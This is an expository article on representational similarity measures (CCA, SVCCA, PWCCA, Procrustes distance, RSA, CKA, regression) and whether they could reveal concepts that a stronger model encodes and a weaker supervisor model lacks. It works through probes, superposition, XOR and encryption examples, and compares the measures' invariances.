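# Can Representational Similarity Measures Find What a Supervisor Cannot See?

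## What it would mean for a supervisor to miss a concept

Representational similarity measures compare the internal activity of two neural networks. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records their internal activity, and applies a measure such as SVCCA, Procrustes distance, RSA or CKA to turn the two records into a single score. Neuroscientists use these measures to compare brains with models, and machine-learning researchers have mostly used them to find out whether separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. The measures might also help with AI oversight, where a person or a weaker model has to check the work of a stronger model. The stronger model may track things in its inputs that its supervisor does not, and comparing the two might reveal them.

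### A small model that checks a larger one

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) sets up several pairs of this kind. In one, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, is given a competitive-programming problem and a program written by the larger Qwen3.5-35B, and has to judge whether the program is correct. Working alone, the small model solves 52.0% of the problems and the large one solves 65.2%.

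The experimenters added a critic that could dispute the program, to help the judge. This helped in three of the five pairs but made essentially no difference in this one, where the judge's score for telling correct programs from incorrect ones fell by 0.2 percentage points. The critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong programs, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

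None of this, including the 13-point gap in solve rates, settles what the small model lacks. Its activations may not track some property that decides whether a program works, or they may track everything relevant and the model may use that information poorly.

Suppose the larger model tracks whether a program's running time grows explosively on a worst-case input, and the smaller model, which acts as the judge, does not. The judge would then tend to approve programs with that flaw. Elasky and colleagues point out that when verdicts serve as a training signal, approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the stronger model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. A developer with a list of exclusive concepts, which the stronger model encodes and the supervisor does not, would know to distrust the judge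 on running time and could time the programs instead.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes the general problem as guiding a stronger model on tasks too hard for the supervisor to solve or judge. Work on weak-to-strong training studies how much good behaviour a weak supervisor's labels can still draw out. A list of exclusive concepts would instead be used to predict where those labels go wrong. Such a list is easiest to specify when the supervisor is also a model, because nobody can record a human supervisor's activations in the same way, short of a brain scan.

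### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, with one number per neuron. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list, so a researcher has to choose one, often the last token's. The researcher runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and writes the activations for each input as a row of a matrix. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. We call the supervisor's matrix X and the stronger model's matrix Y. Row 12 of X and row 12 of Y belong to the same program, but their columns don't correspond, and Y often has more of them.

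A concept is a property of inputs that a model's activations track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not correspond to anything people have a word for. So a list of exclusive concepts could include some that are hard to put into words.

The linear probe is the standard tool for checking whether a layer encodes a given concept. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, and classifies the input by the result. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples and tests them on new ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) fits linear probes to read a word's base form and its inflection (plural, past tense) from language models, and fits small non-linear networks to the same activations. If the non-linear probe succeeds where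 the linear one fails, the layer encodes the information in a form the linear probe can't read. A probe can also succeed because it is able to fit arbitrary labels, so a common control is to refit it on random labels and measure how much of its accuracy remains.

Probes are difficult to use for oversight because they need labels. Someone has to think of the concept beforehand and mark which inputs have it, and a supervisor that lacks the concept is poorly equipped to do either. Similarity measures are appealing here mainly because they need only X and Y, with no labels.

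A layer with a few thousand neurons may also have to encode many more than a few thousand concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concepts in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighboring directions 72° apart. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, and projecting it back onto direction 1 gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The excess is interference from concept 2. Interference is tolerable while few concepts are active at once, though in two dimensions even two can be too many. When concepts 1 and 3 are active, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.19, while the projection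 onto direction 2 is 0.62 even though concept 2 is inactive. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit far more directions that are nearly perpendicular.

Superposition is one reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but finding such a neuron does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows this with two concepts that start out with one neuron each. Rotating that arrangement by 45° makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions remain perpendicular and do not overlap.

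Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the overlap. They train the autoencoder to approximate each activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are a dictionary of learned directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The dictionary typically has several times more directions than the layer has neurons. The usual training loss, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, penalizes poor reconstruction in its first term and large coefficients in its second. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a dictionary entry and guesses what they have in common.

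Barez and colleagues report that between 10% and 50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary are dead, meaning they hardly ever activate. Dictionary entries also do not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out a known concept, according to the evaluations that *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites.

### Four meanings of "cannot see"

Saying that a supervisor cannot see a concept might mean that the information is absent from its activations. Strictly, this means that inputs which differ in the concept produce activations that do not differ accordingly, so no method could recover the concept from them. Such strict absence is probably rarer than it sounds. The small judge takes the whole program as input. If its activations preserve the text, a method that does enough computation could recover whatever follows from the text, including whether the program is correct,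 but that method would then be doing the judging. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that a complex probe may show only that a property can be computed from a representation, not that the representation encodes it. In practice, then, a claim of absence has to specify a limit on the method, such as "absent for any probe of this size".

The concept might instead be present but faint. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a strongly non-linear function). The network classified both perfectly on new data, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance of the activations and the hard one for about 5%. Anyone who looked at the main patterns in that layer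 would find the easy feature and could overlook the hard one.

The concept might also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from trained networks of concepts that do not lie along a single direction: days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a spiral, and token positions on nested shells. How well a linear probe works depends on the shape. A flat boundary can separate any one day on the circle from the others, so a probe for "is it Wednesday?" may work well, but no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from the shell around it.

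Finally, the supervisor may encode the concept in plain form but not use it to produce its outputs. The clearest case comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions with different numbers of layers and found that a linear probe could decode the positions of the pieces even in a version with one layer. They then altered the activations so that the probe would decode a different board, and checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The moves changed in the versions with four and eight layers but not in the one-layer version, so that version encoded the board but predicted moves some other way. Even in the eight-layer model, altering the last two layers had no effect on the moves, although the probe was close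 to its most accurate there.

Unused information also turns up outside board games. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that did well above chance on a property that the experimenters had scattered at random and that was irrelevant to the model's task. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the activations and measures how much worse the model does on its main task. With a single probe direction w, the removal is a projection that replaces the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. A large drop in performance indicates that the model was using the property, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

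These distinctions matter because an analyst who relies on the pattern of activations can report a gap that does not exist and miss one that does. The analyst may fail to find a faint or non-linear concept that the supervisor uses well, but easily finds a concept that the supervisor represents and does not use in its verdict. The remedies also differ. An absent concept requires a better supervisor, or at least a better-trained one. An unused concept may only need training that connects it to the verdict. If the supervisor already uses a faint concept, it does not need to change.

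### Two test cases: XOR and encryption

The logical function XOR is a concept simple enough to work through by hand. Here its two inputs, a and b, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their XOR is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The table shows four supervisors with tiny layers, each paired with a stronger model that tracks a XOR b.

| Supervisor's activations | What a linear probe for a XOR b achieves | Status of the concept |
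|---|---|---|
| a | 50%, and no other probe does better | absent |
| a, b, 0.1 × (a XOR b) | 100%, but the third neuron has only 0.5% of the variance | faint |
| a, b | 75% at best; a small non-linear probe reaches 100% | present, not linearly readable |
| a, b, a XOR b, with an output that copies a | 100% | unused |

Knowing a alone doesn't help predict a XOR b, because b is equally likely to match a or differ from it. If the layer contains both a and b, the four possible inputs sit at the corners of a square, and the two corners where XOR is 1 are diagonally opposite. A straight line can classify at most three of the corners correctly. A probe fitted by least squares does even worse, predicting one half for every input, because neither a nor b alone correlates with their XOR.

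This obstacle is small, though. With one added neuron that computes the product ab, XOR becomes a weighted sum, a + b − 2ab. A network's next layer can compute that product in a single step, so a supervisor may fail the linear test at one layer and pass it at the next without receiving any new information.

Linear readability also comes in degrees. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses, a linear probe can read both a single input and the XOR of two inputs, but the XOR requires much larger weights (up to 40/3, compared with at most 4 for the single input). Standard fitting methods penalize large weights, so they favour the single input. The XOR is linear but faint, and whether a researcher finds it depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

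Othello-GPT offers a natural example of XOR in a trained network. The first study of the model, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that non-linear probes could tell which squares were black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported an accuracy of 98.7% for the best non-linear probe and 75.0% for the best linear one. Always guessing the most common state of each square gets 61.8%. They then relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours", which is a more natural description because the model predicts moves for each colour in turn. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%.

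A piece's colour is, in effect, the XOR of whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is. Othello-GPT encoded whether a piece belongs to the player to move along simple directions. If Othello-GPT had been the supervisor, and an analyst had used only linear probes for black and white, the analyst would naturally have concluded that it barely followed the game. This apparent gap in the model would have come from a mismatch between its concepts and the analyst's labels.

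Encryption is the extreme case of unreadable form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read. Given an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5, it can produce an encrypted 8, which only someone with the secret key can decrypt. If the encrypted numbers are single bits and the addition is modulo 2, the computer has calculated their XOR without learning either bit. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) uses a version limited to sums, while fully homomorphic schemes can evaluate any function. Good schemes also add randomness. *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015) explains that encrypting the same message twice then gives two results that look unrelated.

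Lampinen and colleagues offer this as the extreme case of a system whose visible pattern reveals nothing about what it computes. If a supervisor's activations were encrypted in this way, two programs with the same flaw would look no more alike to an observer than two programs with nothing in common, and the matrix X would resemble noise. Every concept would still be present in X, since the computation uses them all and anyone with the key could read them off. But without the key, no probe that is feasible to run, linear or non-linear, could recover them, since that is what it means for the encryption to be secure.

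This is a worst-case thought experiment, and there are reasons not to expect it in practice. A network that gives readable answers would have to decrypt them somewhere, so its weights would have to contain the key and its final layer would look ordinary. Lampinen and colleagues also note that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that constraints like this one may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a system can compute with a concept without the concept showing in the pattern of its activations. This applies to the stronger model as well as the supervisor, so if the stronger model held an exclusive concept in such a form, the concept would be no easier to find in Y.

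### From a low score to a missing concept

An overseer using similarity measures might run the supervisor and the stronger model on the same inputs and compute a similarity score. The overseer would take a low score to mean that the stronger model encodes something the supervisor does not, then find out what it is and add it to the list. This works only if five premises are true.

1. The score moves when a concept is missing. Picture two supervisors that are alike in every respect, except that one encodes running time and the other does not. The measure has to rate the second as less similar to the stronger model, by enough that a researcher would notice. This is the measure's sensitivity.

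2. The score does not move for other reasons. This is its specificity, and XOR shows what it demands. One network might compute the XOR from two neurons, "a and not b" and "b and not a", by adding them. Another might use "a or b" and "a and b", and subtract. Both networks have the concept. But the first treats the inputs 00 and 11 as identical, and the second treats 01 and 10 as identical, so neither layer can be converted into the other, even by a non-linear rule. Lampinen and colleagues observe that non-linear concepts in general allow such incompatible encodings. The premise requires that differences of this sort do not pass for missing concepts.

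3. The inputs exercise the concept. X and Y contain only what the two models did on the chosen inputs. If every program in the set runs fast, then running time is the same in every row, and a supervisor that tracks it has no occasion to differ from one that does not.

4. Someone can trace the difference to a particular concept. A score is one number for a whole layer, and a developer cannot act on the news that two models are 0.7 similar. Barez and colleagues separate the similarity measures on this ground from what they call model diffing, the search for specific features that differ between two models.

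5. What turns up is a concept that the supervisor lacks, and someone can confirm this. Confirming it means ruling out that the supervisor has the concept in a faint or non-linear form. It also means establishing that the candidate is a real property of the inputs, for which somebody has to understand it well enough to check. The supervisor is a poor choice for that job. A person may do better, unless the concept is one of those that have no human name.

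## The four measures and what each one ignores

The columns of X and Y do not correspond, so every similarity measure has to ignore some differences between the two matrices. The measures vary mainly in which differences they ignore.

### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

If a researcher swaps two neurons in one layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same outputs, but two columns of its activation matrix change places. Subtracting the new matrix from the old one would show a large difference even though nothing of interest has changed. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) starts from this case. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, it should not affect the comparison.

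Reordering neurons is not enough to match two separately trained networks, because one may encode a concept in a single neuron while the other spreads it over fifty. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, mention that Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of neurons in two networks that were, within some tolerance, linear combinations of each other. In the intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small.

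Researchers therefore decide in advance which changes to a layer a measure should ignore. A measure is invariant to a change if its score stays the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the usual choices in a hierarchy. The narrowest class contains only reorderings of the neurons. Rotations and reflections include reorderings and can also mix neurons together, but they preserve the distances and angles between the activation vectors of different inputs. They replace X with XQ, where QᵀQ = I. Invertible linear maps, a broader class, replace X with XA for any invertible matrix A, which may stretch some directions and squash others. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number, is a special case of these maps.

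A measure with too few invariances registers a difference between a network and a copy with its neurons shuffled. One with too many misses real differences, because it cannot distinguish representations that its invariances make equivalent.

For example, suppose two layers encode the inputs of XOR, a and b, each coded as −1 or 1. The first layer has two neurons with activations a and b, so the four input combinations sit at the corners of a square. The second has activations a and 3b, so they sit at the corners of a rectangle. A linear probe can read a and b from either layer, but in the second layer the distance between two combinations depends mostly on b. The measures below give the two layers similarity scores between 0.78 and 1.

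All the formulas assume that the researcher has first centred each column, by subtracting the neuron's average over the inputs.

### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection weighting

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936 to relate two sets of variables. Here, the two sets are the activations of two layers.

1. Choose weights w for the neurons of X and v for the neurons of Y so that the weighted sums Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This gives the first canonical correlation, ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv).
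2. Find the pair of weighted sums with the next highest correlation, subject to the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer.
3. Continue until the narrower layer runs out of directions, then average the correlations. Some researchers average their squares instead.

In practice nobody has to search for the weights. The researcher first whitens each layer, which means changing its coordinates so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. In symbols, whitening replaces X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Y with Q_Y in the same way. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which standard software computes directly. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its main directions.)

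Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. It pairs a with a and b with 3b. Both correlations are 1, so the square and the rectangle get a perfect score.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) brought CCA, which researchers had already used to compare modelled with measured brain activity, to deep networks in *SVCCA*. They treated a neuron as the list of its responses to a dataset, and a layer as the space of all weighted sums of its neurons' lists. They wanted a comparison that ignores invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo such a map. If a layer has activations X and the next layer applies weights W, the result is XW. Changing the activations to XA and the weights to A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, gives the same result.

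Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) adds a step before the correlations, meant to remove noise. It breaks each layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in order of variance, and keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. In a layer of 512 neurons from an image classifier, the first 25 SVCCA directions were enough for nearly full accuracy.

Raghu and colleagues first used SVCCA to track how networks learn. They compared each layer at many points in training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They then saved computation by freezing those layers early.

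The noise-removal step is risky for an overseer because it can discard a signal that holds little of a layer's variance. If the second neuron in the example were ten times as strong instead of three times, a would hold just under 1% of that layer's variance, and SVCCA would discard it before making any comparison.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the plain average because it treats every canonical correlation as equally important. When they compared layers during training with their final state, many of the correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had converged most by the middle of training stayed stable afterwards, while the 100 that had converged least kept drifting, so they concluded that the less converged directions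 were probably noise.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each one. The weight of direction i is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the weighted sum Xwᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of activations of neuron j. Directions that account for more of the neurons' activity therefore get more weight. On artificial data with a known shared part, adding noise dimensions made the plain average badly underestimate the similarity, while PWCCA was largely unaffected and SVCCA fell in between.

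Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare image classifiers trained on correct labels with others trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. In another experiment with networks of different widths, more similar pairs also had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and accuracy.

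The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y generally changes the score. They also depend on the individual neurons of X, so even rotating X can change the score.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation that brings one matrix as close as possible to another. (Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to fit them to a bed. The orthogonal version allows neither.) The distance is whatever mismatch the best rotation leaves:

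d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If X has fewer columns than Y, the researcher can add columns of zeros. The best rotation has an exact formula. Factor XᵀY into its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the singular values, and take Q = UVᵀ. Substituting this gives

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Before anyone used the method to score networks for similarity, Smith and colleagues used it in 2017 to align word vectors from different languages, and it did better than CCA.

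The plain distance changes if all of one layer's activations double. To prevent this, a researcher can scale both matrices to length 1, or report the angle θ whose cosine is ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖). In the example, no rotation turns the square into the rectangle, so the angle between them is not zero. Its cosine is 0.89, which gives an angle of about 27°.

Williams and colleagues built a family of measures around this one and called them shape metrics, because statisticians compare the shapes of objects in the same way. They mainly wanted a dissimilarity score to be a true distance. Such a score is zero only for equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

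One minus a similarity score often violates the triangle inequality. For example, suppose three layers have one neuron each, with activation columns that point in directions 0°, 20° and 40°. The correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between them, so one minus the correlation is 0.06 for each neighbouring pair but 0.23 for the outer pair, nearly twice the sum of the other two distances. Taking the arccosine of the score fixes this, because the angles satisfy the inequality.

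Williams and colleagues proved that the best match over a group of rotations always gives a true distance. They also checked how often common scores break the triangle inequality. One minus an average (regularized) canonical correlation did so for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers. RSA did so for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs.

This matters when sorting a large collection of models, because many clustering methods assume that two items close to a third are also close to each other. It matters little to an overseer with one supervisor and one stronger model.

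### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the matching problem. A brain scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue, and they had no rule for matching those blocks to the units of a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed avoiding this problem by describing each system with a table of how differently it responds to every pair of stimuli, then comparing the tables. The tables for a brain and a model have the same rows and columns, one per stimulus, however many neurons each system has.

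In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs in X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists. With n inputs, each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries, so 100 inputs give 4,950. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) write in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that these dissimilarities show which distinctions a representation emphasizes. A scientist can test a model of a brain region by comparing the dissimilarities it predicts with those measured in the region.

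RSA leaves open how to compare the activation patterns of two inputs and how to compare the resulting tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation across neurons for the patterns and Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, for the tables. Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average, so this version is not invariant to rotations. With Euclidean distances instead, RSA is invariant to rotations and uniform scaling. Because of the ranking, it is also invariant to any change in the distances that keeps their order.

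The Euclidean table for the square has four equal sides and two longer diagonals. The table for the rectangle has two short sides, two long sides, and diagonals barely longer than the long sides. The rank correlation between the two tables is 0.87.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables with one entry for each pair of inputs, but the entries are dot products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to compare networks. Its linear version equals two older statistics, the RV coefficient of 1976 and a congruence coefficient that Tucker described in 1951.

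To compute it, a researcher forms the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when both depart from the average in the same direction. The researcher multiplies K and L entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

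*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA in the first form, as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and the square and the rectangle score 0.78. The second form gives the same number by comparing neurons, since ‖YᵀX‖² adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y. Comparing how two networks relate their inputs is therefore equivalent to comparing their neurons across all possible pairings.

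Other versions replace the dot product with a different function of two activation vectors, called a kernel. The RBF kernel, a common choice, decreases with distance, so it can give more weight to near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that it usually gave similar results to the linear version.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as a widely used tool for both artificial and biological systems, and shows that common estimates of it are biased when the data include only some of the neurons. This bias is a serious problem for brain recordings but a small one for artificial networks, because a researcher can record every neuron in them.

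A reported CKA score can also be ambiguous because CKA has many variants. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) uses 12 names to cover the variants in five code packages. They differ in the kernel, in how they correct for a limited number of inputs, and in whether they take the arccosine of the result. Their scores on the same pair of datasets varied widely, and no simple conversion turned one variant into another. Two published CKA scores may therefore not be comparable.

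### One-way linear regression

The simplest approach is to predict one layer from the other. The researcher fits every neuron of Y as a weighted sum of the neurons of X and reports the share of Y's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖² = ‖Q_XᵀY‖² / ‖Y‖²

Neuroscientists have long used such fits to predict recorded brain activity from the layers of a network. Kornblith and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used them to score the similarity of two networks, but in 2015 Romero and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate larger ones by penalizing a similar prediction error.

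Of the measures here, only regression and PWCCA can give different scores in the two directions. This asymmetry is a nuisance for clustering but useful for oversight, because an exclusive concept is present in only one of the two models. If the stronger model's layer Y contains everything in the supervisor's layer X plus one more concept, Y predicts X perfectly but X does not predict Y perfectly. A symmetric score can show at most that the layers differ, because it would be the same if the supervisor had the extra concept.

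R² also has different invariances for the predictor and the target. An invertible linear map of the predictor leaves R² unchanged, since the fitted weights can undo it. Stretching the target can change R², which measures the share of the target's variance that X explains, so a high-variance neuron that X cannot predict lowers R² more than a low-variance one. In the example, each layer predicts the other perfectly, so R² is 1 in both directions.

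### How the measures are related

Most of these formulas are based on ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared dot products between the neurons of the two layers. Linear CKA computes it from the centred activations without whitening them. Regression whitens the predictor first, and CCA with squared correlations whitens both layers. Each then divides by a total that keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The effect of whitening is easiest to see through principal components. Write uᵢ for the pattern of the i-th principal component of X across the inputs, λᵢ for its variance (up to a constant factor), and u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ for the same quantities in Y. All three measures add up the squared overlaps ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² between the components, but with different weights:

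- CCA gives every overlap the same weight.
- Regression from X to Y weights each overlap by λ′ⱼ, the variance in the target.
- Linear CKA weights each overlap by λᵢλ′ⱼ, the product of the two variances.

A component with little variance therefore counts fully in CCA and hardly at all in CKA, which matters a lot for faint concepts. PWCCA's projection weights are a compromise between the two. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the dot products in the PWCCA formula gives exactly the R² of a regression that predicts the layer supplying the weights.

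Procrustes uses the same matrix, XᵀY, but sums its singular values, while CKA sums their squares. In the example the singular values are 4 and 12, so the weaker neuron supplies a quarter of the Procrustes sum (4 out of 16) but only a tenth of the CKA sum (16 out of 160). Williams and colleagues also define a partial whitening with adjustable strength. With no whitening their measure is the Procrustes angle, and with full whitening it is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation.

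RSA and CKA are also closely related. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Subtracting the row and column averages from the table of squared distances removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The cosine between two such tables is exactly linear CKA. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, points out that this centring step accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, reports that the result covers both linear and non-linear variants. Ordinary RSA omits the centring step and uses ranks, which is why it gave 0.87 for the example and CKA gave 0.78.

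Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide the measures into those that map neurons onto neurons, such as CCA and Procrustes, and those that compare tables of similarities between inputs, such as RSA and CKA. The two groups are more closely related than this division suggests. For instance, Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, a quantity from quantum information theory, between the two Gram matrices.

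Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear probes on two layers agree, on average over many possible tasks. For CCA, if we label every input with a random number and fit a least-squares probe to each layer, the dot product of the two sets of predictions, averaged over random labels, is proportional to the sum of the squared canonical correlations. The averaging matters to an overseer because the concept that decides whether a program is safe is only one of the many labellings that the score covers.

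The table collects the invariances, with the score of each measure for the square and the rectangle in the last column.

| Measure | Invertible linear maps | Rotations | Uniform scaling | Same score if X and Y swap | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | only if the same components survive the cut | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| PWCCA | only in the layer that does not supply the weights | only in the layer that does not supply the weights | yes | no | 1 |
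| Linear regression | only in the predictor | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Procrustes | no | yes | only as an angle or after scaling to length 1 | yes | 0.89 (cosine) |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.78 |

Researchers disagree about which column matters. Raghu and colleagues favour invariance to invertible linear maps because such maps need not affect what a network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues reply that these maps do affect how a network learns. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along high-variance directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large components. They therefore treat the amount of variance along each direction as part of the representation.

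Both arguments are sound, but they fit different meanings of "cannot see". A linear probe without a penalty on its weights detects a concept equally well before and after an invertible linear map. CCA and regression therefore have the right invariance if "the supervisor encodes it" means such a probe can find it. If the worry is that the concept is present but too faint for the supervisor to rely on, those measures discard the information the overseer needs.

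### When there are more neurons than inputs

Invariance to invertible linear maps limits what a measure can distinguish, as a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues shows. If two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and both activation matrices have full rank, then any measure with this invariance gives both layers the same score against any third representation. Full rank here means that no input's activation vector is a linear combination of the others.

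With two inputs and two neurons, each layer consists of two arrows in a plane, one per input. If neither layer's arrows lie along one line, some invertible linear map moves one pair onto the other. The same holds for n inputs and p neurons when the n arrows in each layer point in independent directions. We can add p − n arrows to those in X to complete a basis of the whole space, and do the same for Y. Some invertible linear map sends the first basis to the second, so there is an invertible A with XA = Y. An invariant measure therefore cannot distinguish X from Y.

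CCA gives a score of 1 to every pair of layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. An overseer who ran 2,000 programs through two models with 4,096 neurons per layer would get this score even if random numbers replaced the supervisor's activations. (Centring the columns removes one dimension, so the problem starts at 1,999 neurons.) Regression has the same weakness, but only the predicting layer needs to be that wide to fit any target exactly. The standard remedy for regression is to fit the weights on some inputs and test them on others.

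The scores are inflated well before this point. Two layers of unrelated random numbers, with 1,000 neurons each and 2,001 inputs, have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.5, because each layer's neurons span half of the 2,000 dimensions that remain after centring. Williams and colleagues saw the same tendency in trained networks, where measures with broader invariances needed more inputs to reach a stable value.

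Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they cannot move vectors freely, and the theorem does not apply to Procrustes, RSA with Euclidean distances, or CKA. It also does not apply to SVCCA when keeping 99% of the variance leaves far fewer components than inputs. More data also helps, and it is easy to get with language models because every token can supply a row of the data matrix.

### The test that made CKA standard

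Kornblith and colleagues needed a way to choose between measures without knowing the true similarity of any two layers. They reasoned that if two networks differ only in their random starting weights, the fifth layer of one should resemble the fifth layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten such networks, each with ten layers, to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They checked whether each layer's most similar layer in every other network was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about one time in nine.

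| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, three settings | 80.6% to 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division by the tables' sizes | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, squared correlations / plain correlations | 15.1% / 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, squared correlations / plain correlations | 10.6% / 1.4% |

CKA matched layers almost perfectly, while CCA and its two refinements did little better than guessing, or worse. Changing the SVCCA cut-off from 99% did not help. CKA could also match layers between different architectures. In a network far too deep for its task, it showed that more than half of the layers were nearly copies of the last one. Linear classifiers on the individual layers confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

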